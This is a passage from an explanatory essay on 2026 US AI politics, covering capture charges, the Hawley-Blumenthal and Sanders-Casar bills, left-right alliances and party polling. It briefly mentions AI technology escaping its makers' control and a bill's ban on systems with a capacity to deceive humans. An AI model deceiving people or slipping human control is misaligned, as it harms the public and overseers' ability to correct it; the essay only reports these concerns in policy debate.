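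Zephyr Teachout, an antimonopoly legal scholar, argues against a regulator only for AI in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She groups it with immunity for collusion and the preemption of state laws as three industry requests that would take AI out of ordinary law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare the government's reliance on laws written for other industries to the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They trace much of the trouble with AI to markets that Congress never regulated, such as cloud computing, search and app stores. If the new agency also regulated those markets, part of Teachout's objection would not apply to it, because AI companies would be only some of the businesses lobbying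 it.

Public ownership also has supporters outside the usual camps. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the two companies' products do a lot of good even if the companies never earn enough to satisfy shareholders. Nationalisation would go much further than a public cloud because the government would own the leading models and be responsible for their safety. It would end private capture of the two laboratories, but the government would then be regulating laboratories it owns.

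Critics who agree on open weights can still disagree about other regulation. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, expressed alarm after Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him on X that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune. LeCun thought the aim was to regulate open models out of existence. Khan could share that worry and still want much stricter rules for Meta.

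### Left and right populists for strict rules

A different alliance has formed among people who fear both AI and the companies that make it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute's list of first signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates.

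The signatures are good evidence that fear of superintelligence extends across party lines and beyond people who profit from AI. They do little to show that the signatories share a programme, because the statement did not say who would enforce the prohibition or how. Bannon and Rice, for example, could both sign it without agreeing on whether a federal agency should be able to enter a company's laboratory.

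The bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a few weeks earlier did address such questions. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release an advanced model commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A full year of minimum fines would be less than 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the department might have to impose much larger fines to deter a profitable release.

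Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted AI tests to cover more than catastrophic risks. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, describes a programme for tracking risks to national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Civil liberties and labour protections are also among progressive critics' main concerns. The bill has not left the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, opposes requiring prior approval for AI systems.

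The alliance broadened in January 2026, when conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups met in New Orleans and drafted a declaration of more than 30 principles, which they published in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists its five themes, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a "race to replace" people that would give more and more power to unaccountable institutions and their machines. It therefore treats corporate power and loss of human control as parts of one problem.

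On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon spoke on the same stage at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that both attacked the power of the technology industry, and that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. The two policies would be hard to combine, because China would have less reason to sign a treaty with a government trying to exclude it from the industry.

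### The Sanders and Casar bill

Eight days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It goes much further than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. It would:

- permanently ban superintelligence;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
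- require developers to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The definition of superintelligence is the hardest part of the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for a system far beyond human ability. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll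 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An ordinary chatbot can write a convincing lie, so that test could catch far more than the sponsors intend. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but a company facing dissolution would want the bill itself to state that limit.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Their support fits badly with the theory that safety warnings are meant to protect their employers, since the bill would stop those companies' main project. The companies themselves did not ask for anything so strict. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the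 sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### How Sanders joins extinction to corporate power

Bernie Sanders combines the danger of extinction and the power of AI companies in a single argument. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his Senate office argues that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control. They are racing ahead anyway, it says, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Sanders concludes that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else, and that the public should decide whether to allow it.

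Bernie Sanders has turned an argument close to Garrison Lovely's socialist one into legislation. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on data centres, which his Senate office presented as a way to protect humanity and to stop billionaires from deciding its future alone. The moratorium would reduce the danger from AI regardless of who owned the companies. In June he proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would weaken their owners whether or not AI is dangerous.

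His campaign is a clear counterexample to the claim that extinction warnings must draw attention away from corporate power. It is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but it does not settle whether legislators' time is limited. The summary of the superintelligence bill doesn't mention biased hiring software, surveillance or the pay of data workers, so an AI ethicist could say that these subjects had lost out even in a bill from the left. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is less open to that complaint because it includes civil liberties and labour.

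Sanders is also unusual on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a consensus among left-wing magazines and writers that language models only predict the next word and understand nothing. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program". If AI could never be more than that, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody could build. The capture charge makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge and has spent decades discussing advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals, told Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. Progressive politicians have been more willing to take the danger seriously, and Alex Bores says this is because they hear about it from constituents.

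### Polling by party

Voters disagree less along party lines about the danger of AI than politicians do. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. These supporters must include many voters from both parties. Even if Republicans were 45 percent of likely voters and made up the entire 20 percent who did not support oversight, 25 of every 45 Republicans, or 56 percent, would still have supported it. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and its poll asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the results depend heavily on how the less popular option was worded.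 People can also agree that humans should oversee AI without supporting a particular agency or law.

Party differences are larger on narrower subjects. Cappelletti cites a 2026 poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise. Pew found that in 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats usually favour regulation more than Republicans do, so this gap probably reflects who was president. The gap suggests that voters judge a proposed regulator partly by who would appoint its head.

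### Why there is no joint programme

People who make the capture charge can all criticize the companies and still disagree about the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose, so the proposal is a useful test of how far they agree.

Sanders sees the department as a way to move power from the companies' owners to the public, while a libertarian who follows Stigler expects the companies to capture it. Because they disagree about the state, more evidence of the companies' bad intentions would not lead them to agree. If they learned that Anthropic had lied to Congress, Sanders would want a stronger department, and the libertarian would be more afraid of what Anthropic would do with one.

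Investors expect newcomers to overtake the leading AI companies and fear that a pause would protect the leaders' position, while antimonopoly thinkers want to change the market's structure before trusting competition. Sanders mainly fears a machine that nobody can control, and he would fear it as much from a startup as from Google. A bill that helped startups catch up would please the investors but might, in his view, increase that danger.

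The critics disagree about who the powerful are. Bannon includes investors such as Sacks, while Hemingway worries most about people who would use AI regulation to censor conservatives. An agency that could block an AI model would take power from the oligarchs Bannon opposes and give it to the people Hemingway fears.

Fear of China divides the critics further. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies, not Congress, should police safety, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. A treaty would remove much of Johnson's objection if inspectors could verify it, but Trump has repeatedly described AI as a race that America must win. If Congress created the department now, Trump would also choose its first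 secretary, and he has said that the danger it would be meant to prevent is a hoax.
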